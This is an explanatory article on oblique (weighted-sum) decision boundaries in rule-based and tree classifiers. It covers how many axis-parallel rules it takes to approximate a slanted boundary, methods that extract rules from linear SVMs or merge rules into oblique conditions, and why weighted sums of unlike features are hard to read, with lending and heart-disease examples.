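# Oblique decision boundaries and the readability of rules over combined features

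## What are oblique decision boundaries and rules over combined features?

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" or tumours into benign and malignant. Its inputs are features, which are single variables such as age or income. If each feature has its own axis, every possible case is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are features, called the feature space. The decision boundary is the line or surface in that space where the classifier's output changes from one class to the other. A boundary is oblique when it is slanted relative to the axes, so that the value of one feature at which the output changes depends on the values of the others.

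Suppose a lender looks at two features, yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands, and approves an application if

income − 2·debt ≥ 10.

With debt on the horizontal axis and income on the vertical axis, the boundary is a straight line. It starts at an income of 10 for an applicant with no debt and rises by 2 for every 1 of debt, so someone who owes 5 needs an income of 20 and someone who owes 15 needs 40. The lender approves everyone on or above the line. No income guarantees approval at every level of debt, but a high enough income can offset any debt.

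The policy "approve if income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 15" is easier to state and check than the slanted one, but it is stricter. On the same drawing, it is a horizontal line at 40 and a vertical line at 15, and the lender approves everyone in the corner above the first and to the left of the second. The tip of that corner lies on the slanted line (40 − 2·15 = 10), so everyone who passes the two-part test also passes the slanted one. Some applicants pass only the slanted test. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 5 scores 20 on the weighted sum, as does one who earns 100 and owes 40. The slanted policy approves both, but the two-part policy rejects the first for low income and the second for high debt.

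Each half of the two-part policy is an axis-parallel condition, which compares one feature with a threshold. The slanted policy is an oblique condition, which compares a weighted sum of two or more features with a threshold. The usual notation is w·x ≥ t, where x is the list of feature values, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each value times its weight, and t is the threshold. For the lender, the weights are 1 for income and −2 for debt, and t is 10. The points where w·x equals t form a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. With more than three features, nobody can draw it. The points that satisfy an oblique condition form a half-space, which consists of the hyperplane and everything on one side of it.

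An axis-parallel condition is the special case in which every weight but one is zero, as Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg pointed out in 1994 in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*. They chose the word "oblique" because "multivariate", the term other researchers had been using, also covers curved surfaces, and they wanted a word for flat surfaces at an angle.

### Rules and trees

A rule is an if-then statement whose "if" part joins one or more conditions with "and". *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2026) writes the "if" part as a product of conditions, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, so the product is 1 only when all of them hold. If all the conditions are axis-parallel, the rule covers a box, defined by one interval for each feature (possibly unbounded at one end, as in "income ≥ 40").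 If some are oblique, the rule covers a convex polyhedron, the region on the correct side of every condition's hyperplane.

A single rule can contain both sorts of condition. Behzadimanesh and colleagues learned one such rule from the Iris data, a widely used set of flower measurements, that helps identify the species Versicolor. It applies when 0.86 times the petal length minus the sepal width is at least −0.5, the petal width is at most 1.8 and the petal length is at most 5.2. A reader can check the last two conditions with just a ruler, but the first also requires some arithmetic.

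Many rules come from decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests. A case starts at the top node (the root), goes left or right depending on the result of each test, and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives the example of a small tree for credit applications, trained on simulated bank data. The root tests whether the customer already has a loan with the bank, and if so the answer is no. Otherwise the next node compares the customer's balance with 10,354.5, and a lower balance also means no. The last node compares age with 26.5. Joining the tests along one path with "and" produces a rule, such as "if the customer has no loan and the balance is at least 10,354.5 and the age is above 26.5, approve." The tree has four leaves, so it gives four rules.

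Exactly one of those four rules applies to each customer, because the branches exclude each other. Rules that do not come from a single tree may overlap, in which case the model needs a way to combine them. In the models of Behzadimanesh and colleagues, each rule has a number, and the prediction depends on the sum of the numbers for all the rules that apply.

An oblique decision tree has oblique conditions at its nodes. The lender's policy becomes a tree with one node and two leaves. In *Multivariate Decision Trees*, Brodley and Utgoff (1995) use an equally small example, a class boundary at x + y = 8 that a tree captures completely with a single test of x + y.

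### What it means to read a model

Comprehensibility here means how well a person can read a model, apply it by hand and predict what it will do. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) give a measurable definition, in which one model is more comprehensible than another for a given task if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They distinguish this from whether the model agrees with what people already know. Their example is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but implausible.

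Simulatability is the part of comprehensibility that concerns working out a model's output by hand. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time, though he admits that "reasonable" is subjective. He also notes that the number of nodes in a tree can grow much faster than the length of a path through it. A tree may therefore be far too big to take in as a whole while any single prediction needs only a few steps, so whether it counts as simulatable depends on whether one measures its total size or its path length. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person be able to both inspect the entire model at once and calculate its output, so the study limits the depth of its standard decision trees.

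Lipton uses a separate term, decomposability, for models in which each part makes sense by itself. His example is a tree node that can be described in plain words as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A decomposable model can still be unreadable as a whole. Behzadimanesh and colleagues remark that random forests (collections of many decision trees) are formally just sets of rules with single-feature conditions, yet hardly anyone considers them interpretable, because there are so many rules.

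It helps to distinguish between reading one rule, reading a whole model and explaining one decision. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* draws much the same distinctions and adds that explaining one decision can be easier than describing the model, since a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. For instance, the price of flats may not rise in proportion to their size overall, but for a flat of about 100 square metres, price may change almost linearly as 10 square metres are added or removed. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that a rule set as a whole describes the model, and the individual rule that applies to a case can serve as the explanation of that case.

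Oblique conditions affect these tasks differently. A weighted sum makes a single rule harder to read, but if it replaces a dozen single-feature rules, it may make the whole model easier to read. An applicant who earns 35, owes 15 and has just been refused probably only wants to know why. Much of the disagreement over whether oblique rules are "interpretable" seems to come from people having different tasks in mind.

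### Apples and oranges

In *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (2004), Duch, Setiono and Żurada survey ways of extracting rules from data and compare rules by the shape of the boundaries they can draw. Ordinary single-feature rules cover boxes. Fuzzy rules have conditions that can hold to a degree (a pressure may be a bit low), so their borders are softer. They observe that a small number of rules of either kind often fails to fit the data well, and suggest that handling data that lie at a slant may be more important than softer borders.

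Rules over combined features are hard to understand, however. Duch and colleagues call this "mixing apples with oranges". The lending example is a mild case, because income and debt are both amounts of money and "income less twice the debt" is nearly a concept in its own right. If the lender added age to the sum, a reader would have to work out how much income a year of age is worth.

They next mention another kind of incomprehensible rule, in which several hyperplanes together bound a convex polyhedron (they call it a "union" of half-spaces, but the shape they describe is an intersection). This difficulty is different from the apples and oranges problem. A reader may understand each of five oblique conditions and still have no idea which cases satisfy all five.

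Duch and colleagues conclude from this that designing a rule-based system always means compromising between flexible decision boundaries and comprehensible rules. They advise trying the simplest rules first and moving to more complex forms only if those fail.

The conclusion is plausible, but the passage supports it with geometry and experience, not with a test on readers. Some of the paper's examples also complicate it. The paper suggests that a rule based on distance, such as "the case lies close enough to this typical example", can be intuitively easy to understand, although a distance usually combines several features. It also describes rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold" as covering regions that can be complex and difficult to analyse, although their borders are all perpendicular to the axes. (Even "at least two of these four" is equivalent to six separate rules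 with two conditions each.) So slanted borders and unreadable rules do not always go together. Readability also seems to depend a good deal on whether the reader has a name or a mental picture for the combination.

### Why anyone accepts oblique conditions

People use oblique conditions mainly because features are often correlated or otherwise related, so a slanted boundary can fit the data with fewer rules. If people with higher incomes also tend to borrow more, loan applications scatter along a slanted band, and the line that best separates good risks from bad ones may well slant too. Brodley and Utgoff describe how a single-feature tree has to test the same features repeatedly along one path when the features are numerically related in this way. On the Iris data, the oblique version of Behzadimanesh and colleagues' method needed one rule besides the default, while the single-feature version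 needed four.

Sometimes the combination is a quantity that an expert would have wanted to measure. Behzadimanesh and colleagues give an example with diabetes data from a large American health survey. Body-mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so its logarithm is a weighted sum, log weight minus twice log height. A method that can learn oblique conditions can therefore find a threshold on body-mass index from weight and height alone, and few doctors would object to combining these two different measurements. The resulting model fitted about as well as the single-feature model and was simpler.

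The people who build these models are fairly open about their drawbacks. Brodley and Utgoff describe a tradeoff between large trees that are hard to understand and smaller trees whose individual nodes are hard to understand. Murthy and colleagues note in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information in total, because each test is more complicated. Marton says that oblique splits need fewer nodes but can be less interpretable, especially when many features have non-zero weights, and that single-feature splits suit a lot of tabular data. Behzadimanesh and colleagues measure a model's complexity by counting its rules, conditions and non-zero weights, but they warn that the count mostly reflects how much storage the model needs. The count doesn't reflect that mental arithmetic is harder than comparing one number with a threshold.

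A model limited to single-feature conditions can still be hard to read. Murthy and colleagues note that a tree with axis-parallel tests has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) argues that a decision tree "shatters" even the simple boundary y = x into many if-then-else rules, which are no more informative to a human than a neural network's weights. That is probably too strong, since a person can follow one path through such a tree and get the right answer, which is hardly practical with a large network. But someone who read all the rules might never notice that together they amount to "y is greater than x".

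## How many single-feature rules does it take to imitate an oblique boundary?

Single-feature rules cover boxes, so they can follow a slanted line only as a staircase, as Murthy and colleagues noted. Smaller steps bring the staircase closer to the line, but no finite number of steps reproduces it. For a simple case, we can calculate exactly how many boxes a given accuracy requires.

### Counting the steps

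Suppose two features, x1 and x2, each run from 0 to 1, and cases are spread evenly over the unit square. The right answer is "yes" if x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which is the triangle below the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. We can approximate this triangle by cutting the square into k columns of width 1/k and answering "yes" below a certain height in each column and "no" above it. The best height is where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column.

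Within a column the diagonal drops by 1/k. Left of the middle it runs above the cut, and right of the middle it runs below. This leaves two small right-angled triangles in which the rule gives the wrong answer. Each has a base of 1/(2k) and a height of 1/(2k), so its area is 1/(8k²). With two triangles per column and k columns, the total error is

k · 2 · 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The square has an area of 1, so this is the share of cases that the rules misclassify. An error of 1% therefore takes 25 columns, and an error of 0.1% takes 250. Columns of unequal width give a larger error, because a column of width w adds w²/4 to the error, and the sum of the squares is smallest when all the widths are equal.

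Each column gives one rule for "yes", and everything else is "no" by default, so 25 columns mean 25 rules. A decision tree has no default and needs a leaf on each side of every cut, which makes 50 leaves.

The same count applies to the lender's slanted policy, income − 2·debt ≥ 10, because stretching or flipping an axis turns boxes into other boxes. Suppose debts range from 0 to 45 and incomes from 10 to 100, with applicants spread evenly over that rectangle. The lender's line is then a diagonal of the rectangle. The first of the 25 rules is "if debt is below 1.8, approve if income is at least 11.8", and the second is "if debt is between 1.8 and 3.6, approve if income is at least 15.4". A clerk could easily apply any one of them. Someone who read the whole list might notice that the required income rises by 3.6 whenever debt rises by 1.8, and so recover the weight of 2, but rules learned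 from real data would rarely have such regular steps.

A cautious lender may want rules that never approve anyone the slanted policy would refuse. Every step must then lie entirely on the approving side of the line. Each column now has one larger error triangle, of area 1/(2k²), so the total error doubles to 1/(2k), and an error of 1% requires 50 columns instead of 25.

### Adding features

With d features, one can divide each of the first d − 1 into k intervals. This gives k^(d−1) columns, and one cut along the last feature finishes each column. If all the weights are of comparable size, the hyperplane rises or falls within a column by an amount proportional to 1/k, so the error is again proportional to 1/k. To get the error down to ε, k has to grow like 1/ε, and the number of boxes grows like

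(1/ε)^(d−1),

times a constant that depends on the weights and on d.

In an example with three features, the answer is "yes" if x3 is at most the average of x1 and x2. A grid with k intervals on each of two features has an error of 1/(6k). An error of 1% takes 17 intervals per feature, or 289 boxes, and an error of 0.1% takes 167, or 27,889 boxes. Cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many boxes with two features, nearly a hundred times as many with three, and about ten thousand times as many with five.

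A better layout than a grid can improve the constant but not the exponent, at least if the boxes don't overlap. A box produces errors only if the hyperplane crosses it, because it then gives the same answer to cases on both sides. The only way to keep those errors few is to keep the box small. The crossed boxes must together cover the hyperplane, which has d − 1 dimensions, and covering it with boxes of side 1/k takes on the order of k^(d−1) of them. The same is true of any single-feature decision tree, because its leaves are non-overlapping boxes.

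The calculation assumes that the data fill the space evenly and that every weight matters, and real data often satisfy neither condition. A feature with zero weight drops out of the count. A feature with a small weight needs only a few intervals, because moving across its whole range hardly shifts the boundary. More importantly, real cases tend to cluster. If nearly all of them lie well away from the boundary, a few large boxes can separate the classes, because the staircase and the line differ only where there are few cases. Fewer rules are also needed when features have few possible values. If x1 and x2 are both whole numbers from 1 to 10, ten rules, one for each value of x1, exactly reproduce any boundary based on their weighted sum.

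Clustering can also raise the error rate. If loan applicants know the policy and borrow as much as it allows, they crowd along the line, and the share of wrong decisions is larger than the error triangles' share of the area.

### Five out of ten

Yes/no features can't be divided into intervals, but they too can require a very large number of rules. An example is a rule whose output is "yes" if at least m of n conditions hold. If each condition scores 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is x1 + … + xn ≥ m, an oblique condition with all weights equal to 1. Duch and colleagues note that a single threshold unit computes it. If the weights can differ and the conditions can hold to a degree, the unit becomes a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, and its boundary is a hyperplane.

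Expressing "at least m of n" with plain "and" rules takes one rule for each way of choosing m conditions from n. The binomial coefficient C(n, m) gives the number of rules, which is 252 for "at least 5 of 10" and 184,756 for "at least 10 of 20".

Each of the 252 cases in which exactly five of the ten conditions hold needs its own rule. A plain rule that covers two of these cases can require only the conditions that hold in both, and there are at most four of those. The rule then also covers a case in which only those conditions hold, and wrongly answers "yes". A decision tree that asks about the conditions one by one and stops as soon as the answer is settled has 252 "yes" leaves and 210 "no" leaves.

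The number of rules needed is highest in the middle of the range. "At least 1 of 10" takes ten rules and "all 10" takes one. For "at least 5 of 10", the oblique version is clearly more readable, because a person only has to tick off conditions and count to five. That depends on the weights being equal. If one condition counted 2.7 and another 0.4, the reader would have to add up the weights.

### Turning a hyperplane into boxes

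Some researchers accept the staircase and look for efficient ways to build it. *Rule extraction from linear support vector machines* (Fung, Sandilya and Rao, 2005) starts from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Fung and Rao worked at Siemens Medical Solutions, where the method was intended for software that looks for disease in medical scans. In their patent application for the method, *System and method for feature identification in digital images* (2005), they argue that telling a doctor that a weighted sum fell below a threshold explains nothing, and that American regulators might ask for smaller trials of systems that can explain their conclusions.

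They first train the classifier with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the corresponding features drop out. They then rescale each remaining feature to run from 0 to 1 and flip those with negative weights. All the weights are now positive, the threshold is 1, and the region to be described is the part of the unit cube between the origin and the hyperplane.

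They place a box in this region with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner on the hyperplane. In one version of the method, they choose the box with the largest volume, which gives every feature an equal share of the threshold. With n features, the side along feature i has length 1/(n·wi), so each feature contributes 1/n to the weighted sum at the far corner. If a side would stick out of the cube, they cut it to length 1 and divide the rest of the threshold among the other features. In the other version, they use linear programming to look for the box that covers the most training cases.

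For the boundary x1 + x2 = 1, the largest box is the square from 0 to ½ on both axes, which fills half of the triangle. The rest splits into two smaller triangles, one where x1 is at least ½ and one where x1 is below ½ but x2 is at least ½. With n features, the rest splits into n pieces. In piece i, the features before i satisfy the first rule, feature i violates it, and the later features are free. The pieces don't overlap, so the boxes placed in them don't either. Each piece can be rescaled and treated like the original region, and the method repeats on every piece that still contains uncovered training cases, down to a fixed depth.

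In the two-feature example, every round halves the uncovered area. One box leaves a quarter of the square uncovered, three boxes leave an eighth, and 63 boxes leave 1/128, or about 0.8%. The boxes form the same staircase as the cautious lender's, added from largest to smallest.

With more features, progress can be much slower. *Rule Extraction from Linear Support Vector Machines via Mathematical Programming* (2008), the extended version of the paper, proves that each round covers at least n!/nⁿ of the remaining volume. This minimum is 50% for two features, 3.8% for five and 0.04% for ten. Going by the guarantee alone, five features could take 59 rounds before less than a tenth of the volume was left. Each round can have five times as many boxes as the one before, so the total number of boxes could have 41 digits. The proof shows that the uncovered volume shrinks toward zero, but only experiments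 can show whether the method is practical.

The extended paper, in Diederich's collection *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, reports tests on five datasets. The rule counts below are totals for both classes.

| Task | Cases | Features before and after training | Rules, largest boxes | Rules, boxes with most cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule or not | 274 | 34 → 5 | 38 | 13 |
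| Breast tumour benign or malignant | 683 | 9 → 5 | 37 | 10 |
| Radar signals from the ionosphere | 351 | 34 → 6 | 30 | 9 |
| Heart disease | 297 | 13 → 6 | 32 | 18 |
| Authorship of the Federalist Papers | 106 | 70 → 6 | 10 | 13 |

The rules covered between 79% and 100% of the training cases that the hyperplane had classified correctly, depending on the dataset, class and version. (For the lung data, the paper's text gives one more rule per class than its table.) Extraction took a fraction of a second each time.

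These counts are far smaller than the geometric estimate, (1/ε)^(d−1), which is a hundred million for five features and an error of 1%. The breast cancer data suggest one reason for the difference. A single rule classifies a mass as benign if the cell size is at most 3, the bare nuclei score is at most 1 and the normal nucleoli score is at most 7. It covers 383 of the 435 training cases it could have covered. Most benign samples are evidently clustered at the low end of these scales, far enough from the malignant ones that the slant of the boundary hardly affects how they are classified.

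The other, less encouraging reason is that the datasets are small. A class with 50 training cases can never need more than 50 boxes to cover them, whatever the shape of the boundary. Fung and colleagues also discarded every rule that covered just one case. They measured coverage on the training data and did not report how often the rules agree with the support vector machine on new cases, some of which will fall into the gaps between boxes. The table therefore shows that a handful of boxes can summarise where the known cases are, but not that they can replace the hyperplane.

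Some evidence suggests that the loss in accuracy is modest in practice. *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) compared several extraction techniques on public datasets, medical diagnosis and credit scoring, and found that the rules lost only a small percentage in performance compared with the original classifiers. This fits the idea that real cases often cluster away from the boundary. It is less reassuring for an applicant close to the boundary, where a staircase and a slanted line can give different decisions.

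### Merging boxes into oblique rules

One can also start with many single-feature rules and look for the oblique boundary they imitate. Pindur, Susmaga and Stefanowski (2004) did this by combining simple conditions into weighted sums, for decision-support systems whose rule learners produced too many rules to use. *An Algorithm for Decision Rules Aggregation* (Gudys and Sikora, 2010) presents a method that works on the output of any standard rule learner. Its experiments used an implementation of RIPPER, a widely used program for learning single-feature rules.

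Their method takes the rules for one class at a time. It first closes any open side of a box at the most extreme value in the training data, so that every box has corners. It then computes the convex hull of two boxes' corners, which is the smallest convex shape that contains both boxes. With two features, this is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around them. Where the boxes are neighbouring steps of a staircase, the band runs straight from the outer corner of one step to the outer corner of the next, and this slanted edge becomes an oblique condition.

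The hull also includes space that neither box covered. If the true boundary is a hyperplane and both boxes lie on the correct side of it, the hull does too, so the extra space belongs to the right class. If the boundary bends inwards between the boxes, the hull includes cases from another class. The method therefore checks every merged rule against the training data. It slides each new slanted side back and forth, without rotating it, to find the best position. It then keeps the merged rule only if neither the rule's quality nor the whole rule set's accuracy drops by more than a chosen amount. At the end it removes the artificial sides added at the start, along with any other condition the rule set doesn't need. In one example this reduced a rule from eight conditions to one, a2 − 0.975·a1 ≥ 0.277.

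A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners, which is 1,024 for ten features. Because the number of corners is a practical limit, the user can cap the number of features in a merged rule.

Gudys and Sikora tested the method on 16 datasets. With cautious settings, it reduced the number of rules by 21.5% and conditions by 30.7% on average, while accuracy rose by 1%. With the most aggressive settings they report, rules fell by 32.7% and conditions by 45.5%, while accuracy dropped by 1.3%.

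Individual datasets differed widely from these averages. With the cautious settings, the cut in rules was below 9% on half of the datasets. It was 72% on artificial two-feature data that the researchers had constructed to show the problem, and 81% on the balance-scale data, which record whether a scale with a weight on each arm tips left or right. Merging evidently removes many rules only where the boundary between classes is oblique.

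The balance-scale data also give some idea of how readable the merged rules are. In Gudys and Sikora's example, 12 rules with 38 conditions describe when the scale tips right. Merging reduces these to 6 rules with 11 conditions, three of them oblique. One oblique condition can be rearranged to require that the left weight plus the left distance be at most 4, which is easy to check. Another requires 0.75 times the right distance minus 0.5 times the left weight to be at least 1, a quantity that is hard to interpret.

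Some of the shorter rules are also too broad when read alone. One predicts that the scale tips right whenever the left distance is 1, but the scale tips left if the left weight is 5 and the right side has a weight of 1 at distance 1. The method accepts small losses of accuracy when it removes conditions, and the rules apply in a fixed order, so a reader can't safely treat a single rule as a fact about scales. Part of the reduction in length comes from this looseness rather than from the slanted boundaries. Gudys and Sikora suggest that the new form can help people understand the data, but they did not test this with readers.

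### Many short rules or a few hard ones

Both lines of work face the tradeoff that Brodley and Utgoff described for trees. On the balance-scale data, the cautious settings reduced about 12 rules with 33 conditions in total to about 2 rules with 8 conditions. There was less to read, but the average rule was longer, and each condition could involve several features. In the other direction, the boxes of Fung and colleagues can be read without any arithmetic, but they no longer show the weighted sum that produced them.

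How hard the choice is depends on the accuracy required and the number of features. If the lender accepts an error of 5%, five rules are enough, and it can easily publish them. An error of 0.1% would take 250 rules, and the slanted policy, with one multiplication and one subtraction, is clearly the better one to publish. With six features of different kinds and cases all along the boundary, the lender may need millions of boxes. Each box would be readable, but there would be too many for anyone to read. The alternative is a single sum of six unlike quantities, which fits on one line but may mean nothing to the person who has to use it.

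## Why is a weighted sum of features hard to read?

Most applicants could work out income − 2·debt in a few seconds, and the result means something to them, because both parts are money. Few of the weighted sums that a program learns from data are so convenient. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, age in years, and approves an application if

income − 2·debt + 0.5·age ≥ 30.

A 40-year-old who earns 30 and owes 10 scores 30 − 20 + 20 = 30 and just passes. The condition still fits on one line, but it is much harder to understand, for several largely unrelated reasons.

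### A score without a unit

The 40-year-old's score of 30 adds 10 from money (in thousands) to 20 from age, so it is neither an amount of money nor a number of years. The weight of 0.5 acts as an exchange rate: each year of age makes up for 500 less income or 250 more debt. This describes the policy clearly, but because people don't trade years of age for income, readers have no rate outside the policy to compare it with.

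Body-mass index also combines unlike measurements, but doctors have seen enough patients with an index of 30 to know what such a patient looks like. On the lender's sum, a score of 30 could belong to a 20-year-old who earns 20 and owes nothing, or to a 60-year-old who earns 100 and owes 50, though the two have little else in common.

### Thresholds that move

An applicant will want to know how much income is enough. A single-feature rule such as "income ≥ 40" gives the figure directly. Under the lender's new policy, the required income in thousands is 30 + 2·debt − 0.5·age, so it depends on the applicant's debt and age.

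| | Debt 0 | Debt 10 | Debt 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Age 40 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Age 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Even this coarse table has nine entries. With seven features in the sum, and three values for each of the other six, it would have 3⁶ = 729. Whether an income of 30 counts as high or low therefore depends on the other features. The model is also harder to criticise, because a loan officer who would suspect a misprint in "income ≥ 400" has no experience of weighted sums with which to judge whether a threshold of 30 on the sum is sensible.

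The table is regular, though. Another 10 of debt always raises the required income by 20, and another 20 years of age always lowers it by 10. Paying off 5 of debt therefore always lowers the required income by 10. The effect of paying off debt is simpler to describe here than in a decision tree, where it can depend on which branch the applicant is in.

### Large weights and important features

The size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean a more important feature. When the lender enters debts in thousands, debt has a weight of 2, four times age's weight of 0.5. If the lender starts entering debts in full, the weight on debt has to shrink to 0.002 to keep every applicant's decision the same. The weight on age is then 250 times the weight on debt.

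A credit-scoring example shows how confusing this can be. Martens, Setiono and colleagues, in a chapter of Diederich's collection, print a set of rules for judging loan applicants. One of them, for fairly new clients who apply jointly and own real estate, accepts the application if

savings + 1.11·income − 38,249.74·insurance − 0.46·debt > −1,939,300.

A reader has to work out the scale of each feature before they can interpret its weight. The weight on insurance is about 34,000 times the weight on income. Insurance might matter far more than income, or its values might be much smaller numbers. The threshold suggests the second explanation, because an applicant with no savings, income or debt fails only if the insurance figure reaches about 50.7.

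Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 can make weights more comparable. Each weight is then the change in the score when its feature goes from its lowest value to its highest. If incomes run from 10 to 100, the rescaled weight on income in the lender's policy is 90. But a single applicant with an income of 1,000 would raise that weight to 990, even though income would affect everyone else's score no more than before.

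Rescaling also can't settle what "important" means, because a feature can matter for explaining one applicant's outcome but hardly matter for describing how the lender usually decides. For example, a yes/no feature with a huge weight may decide the outcome for the one applicant in a thousand who has it and make no difference to the other 999.

### Features that stand in for each other

When two features nearly always move together, very different weights can produce almost the same predictions. Suppose the lender knows each applicant's income this year and last year, and the two never differ by more than 1. Here are three possible conditions:

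- 2·(this year) ≥ 60
- (this year) + (last year) ≥ 60
- 5·(this year) − 3·(last year) ≥ 60

The first condition ignores last year's income. The second averages the two years. The third adds 2·(this year) to 3·(the rise since last year), so it favors applicants whose income is growing and counts last year's income against them. If this year's incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 100, and the differences between the years are spread evenly from −1 to 1, any two of these conditions agree on about 99% of applicants. They are therefore hard to distinguish using the data, and small accidents in the training sample may determine which one a program learns.

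A reader who interprets the weights literally will reach one of three incompatible conclusions about what the lender values. The choice of condition also affects decisions about unusual applicants. Someone whose income has jumped from 10 to 28 scores 56 on the first condition, 38 on the second and 110 on the third, and so gets the loan only under the third.

Single-feature rules have a milder version of this problem, since a program may test this year's income when last year's would have worked equally well. But "this year's income is at least 30" is still a fair summary of who gets a loan, whereas a reader could wrongly conclude from the −3 in the third condition that approved applicants tended to have low incomes last year.

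### Arithmetic in the head

Learned weights are rarely round numbers. A program might produce 0.93·income − 1.87·debt + 0.46·age ≥ 28.4. For a 43-year-old who earns 37 and owes 11, the sum is

34.41 − 20.57 + 19.78 = 33.62,

which passes. That takes three multiplications, a subtraction and an addition, and few people can do them reliably without paper.

The reader of a weighted sum also can't usually stop early. With a rule such as "income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 15 and age ≥ 25", this applicant fails the first test, so the reader can skip the other two. In the weighted sum, the total after income and debt is 13.84, well short of the threshold, but adding age lifts it over.

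Rounding the weights to 1, −2 and 0.5 and the threshold to 30 makes the sum easier to compute, but it changes some decisions. A 20-year-old who earns 60 and owes 20 passes the rounded version with exactly 30 and fails the original with 27.6. A calculator makes the original sum easy to compute without changing any decisions, but the score still has no unit, and the reader still can't tell which of several equally good sets of weights to believe.

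### A heart disease rule from a neural network

These problems also occur in rules meant to be comprehensible. *NeuroLinear* (Setiono and Liu, 1997) turns a trained neural network with one layer of hidden units into oblique rules. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, to produce an activation between −1 and 1. The output unit combines the activations into a number between 0 and 1 that determines the class. Because the hyperbolic tangent always rises, a threshold on a hidden unit's activation is equivalent to a threshold on its weighted sum, which is an oblique condition. NeuroLinear looks for a few thresholds that separate the classes.

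The worked example uses the records of 297 heart patients from Cleveland, each with 13 features. Blood pressure and other continuous features are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and most features with several categories each become a set of yes/no inputs.

1. **Train and prune the network.** The network starts with four hidden units. During training, a penalty on the weights pushes the less useful ones towards zero. Setiono and Liu then delete connections with small weights, while keeping accuracy on the training patients at 85% or more. Two hidden units and ten connections remain. The first hidden unit depends only on the patient's sex, and the second on seven inputs.

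2. **Divide the activations into intervals.** An algorithm named Chi2 starts with a separate interval for every activation value in the data. It repeatedly merges neighbouring intervals if a chi-squared test finds too little difference in their mix of classes. It rejects any merger that would give patients from different classes the same description. The first unit ends up with two intervals and the second with three, divided at 0.05 and 0.47.

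3. **Write rules about the intervals.** Each patient now has one of six possible combinations of intervals. A patient is "negative" (no heart disease) if the second unit is in its top interval, or if it is in its middle interval and the first unit is in its lower one. Everyone else is "positive".

4. **Substitute the inputs.** An activation of 0.47 corresponds to a weighted sum of 0.51, since the hyperbolic tangent of 0.51 is about 0.47. The lower interval of the first unit simply means that the patient is a woman. Blood pressure and the other continuous input go back to their original scales.

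The result is a single score with two thresholds:

score = 71.02·I4 + 138.20·I6 − C4 − 47.83·I14 − 21.87·C10 + 65.93·I18 + 100.36·I22

- Rule 1: if score ≥ −53.95, then negative.
- Rule 2: if the patient is a woman and −90.07 ≤ score < −53.95, then negative.
- Default: positive.

The rules classify 86.14% of the training patients and 80.00% of the test patients correctly, exactly as the pruned network does.

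A reader needs the dataset's documentation to find out what the symbols mean. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the fourth feature, C4, as resting blood pressure on admission to the hospital, in mm Hg. The tenth, C10, is the ST depression (a drop in one segment of the heart's electrical trace) that exercise causes relative to rest. The repository lists no unit for it. *Heart Disease Processed Data Sets* gives the codes for chest pain, and AIM-AHEAD's *Heart Disease* describes the feature behind I22 as the number of major vessels that fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray, shows in colour.

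| Input | Meaning | Weight, rescaled inputs | Weight, original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| I4 | Chest pain is not angina (1 or 0) | 0.90 | 71.02 |
| I6 | Chest pain is typical angina (1 or 0) | 1.76 | 138.20 |
| C4 | Resting blood pressure, 94 to 200 | −1.35 | −1 |
| I14 | Exercise brings on angina (1 or 0) | −0.61 | −47.83 |
| C10 | ST depression, 0 to 6.2 | −1.73 | −21.87 |
| I18 | ST segment slopes upwards at peak exercise (1 or 0) | 0.84 | 65.93 |
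| I22 | No major vessels coloured (1 or 0) | 1.28 | 100.36 |

The two columns of weights describe the same boundary. In the first, typical angina and ST depression have almost equal weights, apart from the sign. In the second, the weight on angina is more than six times as large.

Blood pressure has a weight of −1, so a reader can interpret the whole score in mm Hg. Typical angina offsets 138 mm Hg of blood pressure, more than the difference between the highest and lowest blood pressure in the data. Typical angina also counts towards a verdict of no heart disease, although angina is a classic symptom of heart disease. The way doctors selected patients for testing might explain this, but a reader couldn't tell that from the rule alone.

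Age and cholesterol do not appear in the rule, but they may still be relevant, because pruning can remove a useful feature if other features carry much of the same information.

A man with chest pain that is not angina, a blood pressure of 145, an ST depression of 1.4, an upward slope, one coloured vessel and no angina during exercise scores 71.02 − 145 − 30.62 + 65.93 = −38.67. This is above −53.95, so the rule classifies him as negative. It is easy to make a mistake when doing this by hand, because the last step compares two negative numbers.

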